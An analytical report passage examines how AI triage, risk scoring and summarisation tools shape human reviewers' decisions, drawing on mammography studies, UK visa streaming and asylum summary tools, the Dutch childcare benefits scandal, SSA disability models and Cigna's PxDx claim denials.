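*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) found that experts detected just as many cancers later in a session, even though they recalled fewer women and worked faster. The study analysed 360 experts' readings of mammograms from more than a million women in England. Between the first case after a break and the 200th, the share of women recalled fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. This is what one would expect if the experts raised their cut-off for recall and this mainly removed false alarms.

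Norwegian data are slightly less reassuring. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, examined 2.9 million readings and estimated that individual radiologists caught 88.6% of cancers at the tenth position in a batch and 85.9% at the 150th, counting only cancers that at least one of the two radiologists noticed. False alarms fell from 5.4% to 4.3% between the same positions. Backmann and colleagues suggest that a long run of normal scans may lower a reader's expectation of finding cancer, which would be a prevalence effect within a session.

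Changing the order of cases for one of two readers made little difference to how often the pair found cancer. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial covering 1.19 million women in which the second reader went through some batches in reverse. Together, the two readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when their orders differed and 0.87% when they matched.

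These results are evidence against a simple fatigue explanation for trained readers who set their own pace and take breaks when they choose. They are less reassuring about officers who have a daily target and can't stop when their attention fades.

A well-chosen order may improve decisions. In *Enhancing Radiologist Reading Performance by Ordering Screening Mammograms*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2024) compared a random order with one based on increasing breast density and one produced by an AI model. When radiologists read mammograms in order of increasing density, false alarms fell from 14.2% to 10.7% of healthy women, with no loss in cancers found. The AI order made no significant difference. This is one of the few tests of whether an AI-chosen order affects accuracy, though the model grouped scans by appearance and not by risk.

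Reviewers also rearrange their queues. Ibanez, Clark and Staats (2018), in *Discretionary Task Ordering*, studied 2.4 million radiological diagnoses and found that doctors grouped similar cases together and favoured those they expected to finish quickly. Both habits made them less productive overall. The doctors did become more productive when similar cases happened to arrive together, so the time they spent choosing cases apparently outweighed the gain from repetition.

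This supports the institutions' argument that using software to group files saves time, although Ibanez and colleagues measured productivity, not whether the diagnoses were right. It also means that people may not work in the order triage sets. An officer with sixty files to clear might do the easy ones first and reach Rosa's at the end of the afternoon.

### Less time for each case

Evidence on pace comes from the US Patent Office, where examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application. Examiners get less time per application as they are promoted, with roughly half as much at the highest grade studied as at the lowest. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, followed individual examiners through these promotions, using more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012.

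When patent examiners had half as much review time, the share of applications they granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. They also searched less for earlier inventions and rejected fewer applications for obviousness, which takes particularly long to establish.

A promotion changes more than an examiner's time allowance, so Frakes and Wasserman compared promotions that cut the allowance with promotions and pay rises that left it alone. They also controlled for years of experience. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners are unlikely to have simply received better inventions. To judge whether the extra grants were mistakes, the researchers checked whether the same inventions received patents in Europe and Japan, where patent offices spend more on each application. Inventions that examiners approved after a promotion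 cut their time were less likely to receive patents in both Europe and Japan.

Time pressure led to more grants because an examiner who cannot state a reason for rejection must grant the patent, and because approval takes almost no writing. A visa officer short of time might instead refuse more applicants if they have to prove that they qualify, since he could refuse Rosa without checking her explanation. Less time probably pushes reviewers towards whichever decision takes less work, which depends on the office's rules and forms.

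The size of the patent effect is not a reliable guide to the effect in a visa queue, because a visa file may get eight minutes and the patent examiners worked without AI triage. But the comparison raises a question about staffing. The Patent Office gives its junior examiners the most time, whereas an institution that uses triage to save money may give junior staff the "easy" files and only minutes for each.

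Giving the files an AI has sorted as easy to junior reviewers, with less time for each, can be sensible because most of them really are easy and the time saved can go to difficult ones. But a junior reviewer may be less able to recognise the few wrongly sorted files, has less time to look and rarely sees one. Chen and colleagues found stronger reversals among less experienced decision-makers, and Al-Bazzaz and colleagues cite research in which less experienced radiologists followed an AI's wrong suggestions more often. No study here tests low prevalence, short time and junior staff together in an AI-sorted queue.

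*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* models one staffing change that AI triage allows, in which some mammograms get one human reader instead of two, with the AI as the second. One version would cut the workload by 44% but miss one of the cancers that routine screening found, while another would cut it by 37% and miss none. The results are promising, but modelling cannot show whether a radiologist reading alone from a low-risk list would stay as attentive as before.

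In the visa example, a shortage of time could make the effect of a low-risk mix much worse. Suppose hurried or inexperienced officers have a d′ of 1 instead of 2 in the queue where 5% of applicants are ineligible. The cut-off that minimises their mistakes rises to 3.44, at which they would catch fewer than 1% of the ineligible applicants. They would make almost as few mistakes if they approved everyone without reading the files. If a miss were ten times as bad as a false alarm, officers using the best cut-off would catch 44% of ineligible applicants with a d′ of 1, compared with 75% with a d′ of 2.

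An office that tracked only the share of correct decisions would hardly notice the loss, because if both kinds of error were equally serious, the careful officers would be right 96% of the time and the hurried ones 95%.

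## What has happened in visa and asylum processing?

From 2015 to 2020, the British Home Office used software called the streaming tool to rate visa applications red, amber or green by risk. Officers saw the ratings, had higher daily targets for lower-risk applications, and needed a manager's agreement to approve a red one. David Bolt, then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, examined the tool while it was running and published *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (2017). The report gives refusal rates by colour, a kind of data that institutions using triage rarely publish.

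### Red, amber and green

The tool put each application through a series of yes-or-no questions and rated it green, amber or red. Green meant low risk, often because the applicant had complied with the terms of earlier visas. Amber meant that the evidence was limited or evenly balanced. Red meant that the applicant's circumstances suggested a "greater likelihood of refusal". Istanbul also had a "super green" category for files that needed little or no judgement, which it could give to staff one grade below the usual visa officer. The Home Office supplied the tool with data on known abuses, such as visitors who had broken the conditions of their visas, and updated it with intelligence and feedback from officers.

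The definition of red refers to the office's likely decision, not the applicant's likely behaviour. An officer who opened a red file therefore learned, before reading the evidence, that similar files tended to end in refusal, which could bias the officer's judgement.

The colour also set the pace of work. These are the figures for visit visas at Croydon in January and February 2017, with the time per file worked out for a day of seven and a half hours:

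| | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,560 | 3,662 | 6,421 |
| Approved | 96.4% | 81.1% | 48.6% |
| Refused | 3.6% | 18.9% | 51.4% |
| Daily target per officer | 75 | 35 | 25 |
| Time per file | 6 minutes | 13 minutes | 18 minutes |

Istanbul's target for green files was 70 a day. In late 2016 its officers averaged 137 visit decisions a day across all colours, or just over three minutes each. Managers told inspectors that this was partly due to borrowed staff and longer working days.

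Croydon's refusal rates for red and green applications differ by 48 percentage points, but the published data don't show how much of that gap comes from the label and how much from differences between the cases. Amber and red files also got extra checks, such as phone calls to employers, so the colour affected what evidence officers had as well as how it looked to them.

A red rating did not mean automatic refusal. Croydon's officers approved about 3,100 red visit applications in two months. Among people applying to settle in the UK, they approved 72% of those rated red and 62.5% of those rated amber. If the colours had dictated decisions, the amber approval rate would have been higher. However, Bolt does not say how many settlement applications there were, and officers had far more time for them, with a target of 12 a day.

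A fault at Croydon could have provided better evidence. Someone temporarily deleted one question from the tool, and some files that would normally have been green came out amber. Comparing decisions on those files with those on similar files from the weeks before would have shown the combined effect of the amber label and the extra checks. Allegheny County's faulty risk scores gave researchers a similar natural experiment. Bolt's report mentions the Croydon fault only because it created extra work.

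### Checks that depended on the colour

An officer who wanted to approve a red visit application had to get a manager's agreement first. Refusing a green one also required a check. But no manager had to review a green approval or a red refusal unless another rule applied, for example because the applicant had a bad immigration record.

This arrangement is stronger evidence of the tool's influence than the refusal rates, which could come entirely from accurate sorting. If two applicants had identical papers but the tool rated one red and the other green, the red applicant needed two people to agree to a visa and the green applicant needed only one. This difference in treatment is documented, and it applied whatever the officers thought of the colours. It remains unproven how many officers refused red applicants to avoid the extra step. Approval was plainly easier for a green file, but the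 easier decision for a red file isn't obvious, because writing a refusal notice also took work.

The checks also determined which mistakes the office could find. Croydon approved about 13,100 green visit applications in those two months, 55% of all its visit decisions, and the mandatory checks covered none of them. If 2% of those approvals had been wrong, the office would have issued about 260 visas by mistake, all missed by these checks. The checks would also have missed any wrong decisions among the roughly 3,300 red refusals. Managers could find mistakes mainly where an officer had disagreed with the tool, so their findings would tend to make officers look fallible and the tool reliable.

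Random checks could have covered the decisions that agreed with the tool, and the office's rules provided for managers to sample decisions afterwards. But Croydon's managers told inspectors that they had been unable to do any sampling. The office had five managers instead of the agreed eight, and officers departed from the tool's colour ratings more than 3,600 times in two months, or nearly 90 times each working day. Bolt thinks this volume may explain why managers left other tasks undone. In effect, managers were busy checking these departures, which left them no time to sample decisions that agreed with the tool.

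Even a manager with time to check approvals might have found little to check, because office guidance told officers to keep no copies of documents when they approved a green application and to justify the decision in a note instead. At Croydon, 25 of the 40 approval notes that inspectors sampled were generic or incomplete. Several used a template that included the words "Streamed Green. Risk assessment – Low" and said nothing about the applicant. In 81 of 409 cases across both offices, inspectors could not tell from the surviving papers whether the decision was reasonable.

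One such template note accompanied an amber application from a man who wanted to spend three months with his British wife. She was to pay for everything but had just over £400 in her account. According to the note, officers had completed a second level of checks, but the Home Office later admitted they had not. It defended the approval partly by pointing to her regular deposits, and the man left after a month. The decision may well have been right, but a later reader could not have judged that from the note.

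The colours weren't the only cause of poor records. Istanbul used them too, but none of the 40 approval notes sampled there was generic or incomplete. Croydon's staff shortages and a local habit of copying and pasting look like better explanations.

Bolt warned that confirmation bias could turn the tool into a "de facto decision-making tool", but he did not find that this had happened. Staff told inspectors that the ratings were usually right and that they treated them only as a guide. The closest thing to direct evidence is that when inspectors disputed some decisions, managers "appeared to use the streaming rating to justify" them. The officers who made those decisions could still have reached them from the evidence.

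### The discrimination challenge

The tool also based its ratings partly on nationality. *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023) describes a legal challenge brought in early 2020 by the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a digital rights group. The two groups argued that the tool discriminated unlawfully by race and contained feedback loops that could lead to further discrimination. In such a loop, refusals of applicants of one nationality would raise that nationality's risk rating and lead to more refusals, much as police patrols multiplied in Ensign and colleagues' model.

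The Home Office withdrew the tool in response and told staff on 6 August 2020 to stop using it. No court ruled on the claims, so unlawful discrimination remained an allegation. The tool did use nationality, but no one established the size of any feedback loop.

The replacement may have kept a weaker version of the loop. Since October 2021, officials have again been able to examine some nationalities more closely, under a ministerial authorisation that makes this form of discrimination lawful. A nationality can join the list because many of its citizens have claimed asylum in the UK, or because officers have refused many of them under rules that deal mainly with deception. Closer examination presumably uncovers more deception, which helps keep the nationality on the list. Neal reports that officials update the list about twice a year, but he doesn't measure whether closer examination keeps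 nationalities on it.

### The replacement rules

The Home Office's first replacement in 2020 used four simple criteria, which staff checked by hand: the applicant had travelled to the UK or Ireland in the past five years, or had lived in certain European countries; the trip cost no more than a tenth of the applicant's annual income; the applicant, or whoever was paying, had been in work for two years; and the visit was for less than a month. An application that met at least three was "non-complex" and went to a junior officer. The rest were "complex" and went to a more senior one.

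Rosa, the invented dental nurse, had never been abroad but wanted to stay for only three weeks. If she had been in her job for two years and the trip was cheap enough, these rules would have sent her to the junior officer. The deposit in her bank account would not have affected her routing.

In November 2021, the Home Office moved the sorting to a partly automated database, the Complexity Application Routing Solution. It also matches applications against risk profiles, which combine nationality with other details. Neal's inspectors examined 42 of these profiles. One sent applications from four low-risk nationalities straight to the non-complex queue, and the other 41 sent matching applications to the complex queue.

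One of those profiles covered everyone of a particular nationality who applied for a six-month visa at a particular kind of location. The Home Office justified it with data showing that around 6% of matching visitors had claimed asylum after getting a visa, so about 94% had not. The inspectors also couldn't see how the profile would reduce the risk, since it required no specific checks. The Home Office replied that using a more senior officer was itself additional scrutiny. That is a fair answer, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that routing only allocates work.

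### What the officers saw

The new system did not hide the sorting from officers. Staff copied the routing notes into the case record. Managers told Neal's inspectors that they wanted officers to see information about known risks, because an officer unaware of a risk might make the wrong decision. Junior officers would have known the category of their cases anyway, since they were supposed to receive only non-complex cases.

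Most officers said they ignored the routing result. One junior officer told inspectors, "I wouldn't waste my time looking to see why." Inspectors also watched officers at work, and officers with complex files did not appear to consider the result. The inspectors then read a random sample of 100 applications from around the world. In 81, they were completely satisfied that there was no evidence of routing influencing the decision. In the other 19, the officer had written that they had taken the routing into account. Staff said this was standard wording, and the Home Office said it was meant to show that an officer of the right grade had made the decision.

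Neal concludes that officers were, overall, deciding applications on their individual merits. This is reassuring, but 81% is not the share of decisions shown to be free from influence, because reading a file can reveal influence only if the officer recorded signs of it in the notes. The recruiters and bankers in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment could not accurately report how far they had relied on an AI, and visa officers may be no better at it. The 19 cases do not show influence either, if the line really was standard wording.

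A Home Office manager said that under the old system "red was refuse and green was issue", while the new routing "doesn't influence the decision as much as it used to". The first remark is an exaggeration, since officers at Croydon approved nearly half of red applications. The second is only an impression, but the manager was defending the new system and still conceded that it had some influence.

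Refusal rates by route would have helped, and the 2023 report does not give them. It does give waiting times, for all the visit applications received on 1 November 2022:

| | Applications | Decided within 15 working days |
|---|---|---|
| Non-complex | 3,091 | 91.9% |
| Complex | 2,660 | 50.4% |
| Moved from non-complex to complex | 529 | 29.9% |

Complex cases are therefore known to take longer, and applicants pay the same standard fee whichever queue they are in. It is not known whether the same papers are more likely to be refused in the complex queue, or whether the gap in refusals narrowed after the colours were removed.

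### Old pressures in new places

Junior officers who doubted an application could pass it to a senior colleague, but it then did not count towards their target of 40 to 50 decisions a day. They rarely heard whether they had been right to pass it on. This gave them a reason to approve borderline cases. Judging by the waiting-time figures, they still passed on about one non-complex application in seven, though the pressure could have reduced the number.

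The Home Office's new guidance addressed the worst fault in the old checks by requiring daily reviews of 10% of both complex and non-complex decisions, whether or not the officer had followed the expected course. A manager or colleague had reviewed 16 of the 100 applications in Neal's sample. But the inspectors found that offices did fewer reviews when many new staff arrived, which is when mistakes are most likely.

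Meanwhile, an imbalance much like the old one had returned informally. Applications from one nationality matched risk profiles so often that the prescribed checks created a lot of work. According to one manager, the office therefore let officers decide first and sent only the applications they wanted to approve to the checking team. Refusals stood without the additional checks, so an applicant with genuine documents could be refused without anyone verifying them.

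Some staff had also begun keeping their own risk lists. One office sent applications from certain visa centres to senior officers even when the result was non-complex. Inspectors also found an office that required all first-time travellers from Africa to be referred to a senior caseworker. They could not establish a legal basis for this rule, which was not in the official routing. Staff evidently still sorted people by similar characteristics after a label was removed from the software.

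The system also helped detect fraud. In a single week, Croydon's checking team found 80 to 100 forgeries in applications the system had sent it, notably more than the office used to find. A fair assessment of the routing has to count both these forgeries, which included bank statements, and the delays to honest applicants.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

Asylum claims are harder to sort by simple rules, and the Home Office has used AI mainly to condense the evidence. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. Asylum Policy Search finds and summarises the department's guidance on conditions in the claimant's country. Neither tool labels claims, but because both generate new text, they can omit or distort facts.

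The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of the summary tool in 2024. Caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts an average of 23 minutes (32%) faster than caseworkers without them. Quality assessors upheld a similar share of sampled decisions from both groups. The department concluded that the tool had not affected the quality of decisions.

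But specialists read every summary before any caseworker saw it, and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or missing information. Caseworkers handled the claims whose summaries were removed in the usual way. The pilot therefore tested what happens when people receive summaries that an expert has already approved, and did not test what caseworkers do with a bad one. The comparison group also logged only 95 cases, so the pilot could easily have missed a modest change in quality. None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions, but this is weak evidence, for the reason already given about recruiters and bankers.

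The summaries in the pilot did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the software simple. The omission made errors harder to trace and made the tool less useful to caseworkers, some of whom said it saved them little time.

The Home Office gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026 and no longer checked every summary. Open Rights Group found in October 2026 that Home Office experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July, and that claimants are not told when AI has summarised their case. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, citing the group's full report, reports that the experts checked 203 summaries, of which 22% failed. They then examined 56 at a second stage, and 30 of those failed.

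Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 45 of the 203 summaries failed the first stage and 139 passed, which leaves 19 unaccounted for. The second stage covered summaries that had failed or that someone had flagged. The 30 confirmed failures were 15% of the total.

Open Rights Group contrasts these figures with the pilot's 9%. The comparison is suggestive, but the two checks used different standards. The pilot removed summaries for missing information. According to Illingworth, the newer marking form scores whether a summary leaves out the most important facts, but a low score on that point alone cannot make it fail. A summary fails if experts judge it useless for getting to know the case or too inconsistent with the facts. The live failure rate could therefore understate omissions, the problem critics worry about most. It could also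 include merely unhelpful summaries that the pilot might have let through.

The bigger change is that experts caught the faulty summaries first in the pilot, whereas in live use nearly all of them would have reached a caseworker without an expert seeing them. If the sample were representative and every one of the roughly 70,000 cases handled in those four months had a summary, a 15% failure rate would mean about 10,000 faulty summaries. Both assumptions are uncertain. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, and the 70,000 is an estimate based on its monthly caseload.

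Nobody has shown that a faulty summary changed the outcome of a claim. Showing this would require comparing decisions made with and without the summary on the same claim, or at least tracing a wrong refusal back to a fact the summary omitted.

### "Trained caseworkers" decide

In response to critics, a Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that asylum decisions "are made by trained caseworkers" and that the AI tools only help them find their way around interview records and policy information, according to Bot Mutiny. The department also promised to publish updated evaluations. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, a minister said that caseworkers must read all the evidence specific to the claimant before they decide, and that quality checks assess whether they have considered every document.

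If caseworkers read the transcript every time, an omission in the summary should matter much less, because they will find the missing fact there. But the summary may still influence how they read the transcript, as happens with anchoring.

Illingworth sees a contradiction between the rule and the claimed savings. The 23 minutes came from time spent reviewing the transcript, so he argues that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. This is slightly overstated, because people can read a long document faster when they already know what it is about, and caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. But a saving of nearly a third is large for a reader who skips nothing. At least some caseworkers probably skimmed passages they would otherwise have read, although the pilot did not record what they read.

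Claimants are in the best position to notice an omission, but Illingworth points out that they never see the summary of their interview, although they are allowed to correct the record of it. Caseworkers can report faulty summaries to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Faults may be rare, or busy caseworkers may not report them. The failures among the 203 make the second explanation more likely.

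Less is known about the policy-search tool, which reached all asylum decision-makers in July 2025. In its pilot, the Home Office found that the tool saved an average of 37 minutes a case, and users said it gave them enough information for 82% of their queries. Open Rights Group objects in *Digital Privacy* that the guidance notes the tool draws on are themselves summaries, so it produces "summaries of summaries" from documents that may be out of date. The group fears that overstretched caseworkers will rely on the tool too much, but gives no example of this leading to a wrong decision. A ministerial answer said that experts were still testing the tool. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that this testing had ended by August 2026, which makes the Home Office less likely to discover any such decisions.

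As of April 2026, the department had also not confirmed whether it would publish its own data protection assessments for the two tools, according to a written answer from a Home Office minister (Tapp, 2026, *Asylum*).

The tools also entered a system that was already making many mistakes. The Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure* cites a finding by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, that 42% of sampled asylum decisions in the year to May 2025 had "significant or fail errors". That period ended before either tool had reached all caseworkers. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, Tuckett (2026) found that the main decision-making units had missed their quality targets for over two years, and blamed rushed recruitment, compressed training and a management focus on output.

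This record supports arguments both for and against the tool. A tool that clearly summarized a 50-page interview could improve on caseworkers' earlier practice. But inexperienced caseworkers under pressure to produce decisions are also the least likely to notice what a summary omits. And because so many decisions contain errors anyway, finding a similar share of flawed decisions in both groups of a small pilot is a weak test of the tool.

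Open Rights Group also questions whether the summaries saved time overall. After April 2026, the monthly number of initial asylum decisions was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. Any time the tool saved has therefore not appeared in the totals. These figures don't show that the tool slowed anyone down, because many other things could have caused the change, including differences in staffing and in the kinds of claims being decided.

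### Canada's triage and Britain's enforcement tool

In Canada's visitor-visa triage, software can approve a routine applicant's eligibility. Unlike British officers, who saw the colour ratings, the Canadian officers who handle other files are not supposed to see the system's analysis or know the triage rules. If this works as described, they have no red label to defend or get permission to contradict.

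The drawback is that routine applicants' eligibility gets even less human attention than it did for green files at Croydon, where an officer had six minutes for each. The software's errors about these applicants will usually be in their favour, so they will have no reason to complain.

The fear that Canadian officers are more suspicious of applicants outside the routine group remains unproven and rests mainly on one immigration lawyer's experience. The department could compare refusal rates just either side of the line between routine and other applications, the method Albright used in Kentucky. This would show whether routing affects refusals, but not whether officers were suspicious or merely cautious.

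British immigration enforcement uses an AI tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). Open Rights Group's *New report* describes it as an opaque tool for prioritising and assessing cases. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained Home Office documents about IPIC and reported in 2024 that officials must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation, but don't have to explain why they accept one.

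If so, IPIC has the same kind of imbalance as the streaming tool's checks. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people rejected fewer AI suggestions when doing so took more work, though they were no less accurate overall. This gives some reason to expect an effect here, so the extra explanation is evidence of a pressure to agree with IPIC. Finding out whether that pressure leads officials to accept bad recommendations would require figures on how often they reject IPIC's advice and how often they are right to do so.

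### Fast and slow tracks without AI

The Home Office routed asylum claims long before it had these tools. Its Detained Asylum Casework process decides some people's claims while they are in detention. The UN Refugee Agency describes its audit of decisions on this track as the first public one (UNHCR, 2023). Ministers suspended an earlier track, the Detained Fast Track, in July 2015 after the High Court found its appeal rules structurally unfair. The problem with that track was its speed, and no software was scoring the claimants.

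In 2023, the Home Office sent straightforward asylum claims through a streamlined process meant to help claimants and reduce a large backlog. Some of the staff were borrowed from other departments. Over 13,000 adults and nearly 500 children received asylum this way, according to *An inspection of asylum casework* by ICIBI, the inspectorate that also published Bolt's and Neal's reports. The process also freed experienced caseworkers for more complex claims, the benefit that institutions expect from AI triage.

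The Home Office chose claims for the track that were likely to succeed, so a high grant rate would be expected even if the track did not make caseworkers more generous. The track did change who decided claims and how much checking took place. ICIBI found that the department had sacrificed routine quality assurance across its asylum casework to increase output.

The backlog drive also had the same gap as Croydon's checks. The Home Office counted withdrawn claims as completed cases, and withdrawals made up 22% of all asylum decisions after June 2022. Only one of those withdrawals went through formal quality assurance, even though a wrongly recorded withdrawal can end a genuine refugee's claim without anyone assessing it.

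## What has happened in benefits and insurance claims?

Triage gives reviewers of benefits and insurance claims very different things. Dutch officials received a risk score without reasons. Examiners at the US Social Security Administration (SSA) receive claims that a model has picked as likely to qualify for benefits. Doctors at the American insurer Cigna receive batches of claims to refuse. In a trial in Colorado, staff who decide unemployment claims received draft questions to send to claimants.

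| | What the reviewer receives | What happens without the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | A high risk score with no explanation | Low-risk applications go through, and payments to high-risk families stop |
| SSA's Quick Disability Determinations | A claim that resembles past awards | The claim enters a faster process |
| Cigna's PxDx | A batch of claims whose diagnosis and treatment codes do not match | Claims with matching codes get paid |
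| Colorado unemployment trial | Suggested topics and draft questions | Nothing |

### A risk score without reasons

Dutch childcare benefit covers part of what parents pay for day care, up to 96% for those on low incomes. The tax authorities pay it in advance and settle the exact amount later. In 2013 they introduced a "risk classification model" to find inaccurate applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model worked, relying largely on an investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority.

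The model's developers compared correct and incorrect past applications and assigned points to several dozen risk factors. The more a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher it scored. Low-scoring applications were approved automatically, so nobody checked them for errors. The highest-scoring ones went to a civil servant, who could label the family as fraudulent.

A family's payments stopped as soon as the model selected it, with no human involved in that step. A family with a nursery bill due at the end of the month could be in trouble before any official had opened its file.

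The official who opened a flagged file had no information about why its score was high. One of the risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. An official who knew this could have discounted that part of the score, but without that information, officials could only assume that something in the file was wrong and look for it. Confirmation bias could easily arise in these conditions, but showing that it did would require knowing how officials would have treated the same families without a flag. The wariness that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found among Dutch civil servants came after the scandal, so it is a poor guide to how officials treated flags before it.

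The rules officials applied probably did more harm than any bias in how they read the files. The authorities could reclaim everything a family had received over a missing signature on the childcare contract or a late payment of the parents' own share. If two families each spent €15,000 a year on childcare, a missing signature would leave a poor family reimbursed at 96% owing €14,400, and a rich one reimbursed at 33.3% owing about €5,000. Parents who had been labelled as fraudsters by officials and owed more than €3,000 were presumed to have acted with intent or gross negligence, and lost the right to repay in instalments.

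Under rules this strict, being selected for review could ruin a family even if the reviewer was impartial. Suppose there are 1,000 Dutch families and 1,000 families without Dutch citizenship, and 20% of each group have made a small paperwork mistake. The model sends 100 of the Dutch families and 300 of the others for review. If officials treat every file identically, they will find mistakes in about 20 Dutch files and 60 others, and reclaim all the money in each case. About three times as many families in the second group lose the money, although both groups made mistakes at the same rate and no official discriminated. If the rules had let parents supply a missing signature, the same model would have caused mostly delay and inconvenience.

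Officials also showed prejudice that did not come from the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants of that nationality. Some called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". Officials had selected these people by hand, using database searches. The authorities also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of fraud detection, which gave them a reason to reclaim money whether or not the accusations were right.

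A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. The Cabinet admitted that parents with a foreign or second nationality had been more likely to face investigation. It disputed Amnesty's conclusion about the model, arguing that a yes-or-no question about Dutch citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor, but this is hard to accept because the answer changed the score.

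By mid-2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims. Not all of these cases should be attributed to the model, which Amnesty International calls a small but important part of the scandal. Its later summary, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), adds that the model learned from experience and that this produced a "discriminatory loop". Such a loop is plausible for the reasons Ensign and colleagues give about police patrols, but measuring it would require the model's scores over several years.

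### A fast lane to approval

The Social Security Administration (SSA) runs the largest system for deciding individual cases in the United States, and its claimants can wait a long time. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports that nearly 110,000 people died between 2008 and 2019 while waiting for a final decision on their disability claim. A successful claimant typically receives around $270,000 over a lifetime, plus health cover, so wrong approvals are expensive.

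Quick Disability Determinations use a predictive model to find claims involving impairments that usually lead to an award. The agency's regulations reserve the process for claims that are very likely to succeed and easy to verify. For example, a claimant with an aggressive cancer and clear hospital records might get a decision without a hearing. Selection helps the claimant here, unlike in the Dutch arrangement.

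An examiner who knows that the model put a claim in the fast lane as a likely award may look less carefully for reasons to refuse it. Glaze and colleagues describe which claims the process selects and the hearings it saves, but they don't measure its effect on examiners' judgement. Comparing claims on either side of the model's cut-off could measure that effect.

The SSA's appeals office built a second model, which used administrative data to estimate each pending case's chance of an award. Staff generally handled the cases most likely to succeed first, but the agency did not show adjudicators the predictions, to avoid prejudicing the outcome.

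That precaution looks wise in view of the model's accuracy. According to SSA officials, it expected awards in about 10% of cases, whereas the average rate of fully favourable decisions was 2.5% to 3%. Even if every one of those decisions had been among the cases it picked, at least seven in ten of its picks would have been wrong. Adjudicators who saw the label "likely award" would have been reading a mostly mistaken one, yet the same predictions were good enough to move deserving cases up the queue. (Adjudicators might still have guessed what an early place in the queue meant.)

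The appeals office also tried grouping similar cases into small batches for the same staff who would have handled them anyway. This appeared to reduce processing time and the need to redo faulty cases. It is a rare example of an AI-sorted queue with a reported effect on errors as well as speed. However, the office used the batches only for a limited time, and Glaze and colleagues say only that they "appeared to" have these effects.

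### Denials signed in batches

The American news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 on a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". A doctor's bill to an insurer carries one code for the diagnosis and another for the test or treatment. PxDx checks the two codes against a list of acceptable pairs. If the pair is on the list, Cigna pays the claim automatically. If it isn't, the claim goes to one of Cigna's own doctors, called medical directors, for denial.

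Internal records obtained by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum showed that Cigna medical directors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One director, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in January and February. A former Cigna doctor called the work "click and submit" and said 50 denials took about ten seconds.

These numbers make it implausible that the doctors were reading the files. Spending five minutes on each of Dopke's claims would have taken about 10,000 hours, the work of about thirty doctors working full time for those two months. The company also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled.

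Cigna's reply makes some good points. Cigna (2023) says that PxDx speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap treatments. In a fuller statement, Cigna says the process covers about 50 procedures, pays 94% of the claims it reviews automatically, and takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. A doctor whose claim is denied can resubmit it with a corrected code, and doctors in Cigna's network shouldn't pass the cost on to the patient. The company also says that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims and that they review claims whose codes don't match.

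If 94% of claims were also paid in early 2022, the 300,000 denials would imply that around five million claims passed through PxDx in two months. But the 94% has no bearing on whether a doctor considered the remaining 6%. It would be more useful to know how many of the mismatched claims medical directors decided to pay after looking at them. If they paid a tenth, the review was changing some decisions, but if they paid almost none, either the software was nearly always right or the doctors weren't checking.

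Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. Cigna said it was "incorrect" that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. The company did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

Part of the disagreement is about whether matching codes is clerical work or medical judgement. Cigna compares PxDx with Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, which also refuses bills without a suitable diagnosis code. ProPublica answers that Medicare's automatic check catches wrong codes and does not reject claims on medical grounds. A doctor's signature would add nothing to a clerical check, but Cigna's letters carried one and told patients that their treatment was "not medically necessary", a judgement that takes longer than 1.2 seconds.

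The best evidence of what PxDx does to outcomes comes from a 2014 Cigna presentation. The company was then paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the patient's file. Officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per denied claim, and Cigna added it. By the company's own estimate, it would have paid these same claims without the triage, a comparison that is usually missing.

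Those earlier payments had not involved careful review either. Muney explained that a conventional review could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as the test, so it was cheaper to pay. PxDx replaced these unexamined approvals with refusals that also received almost no review. Some of the refusals were presumably right, since insurers receive bills for tests that patients don't need.

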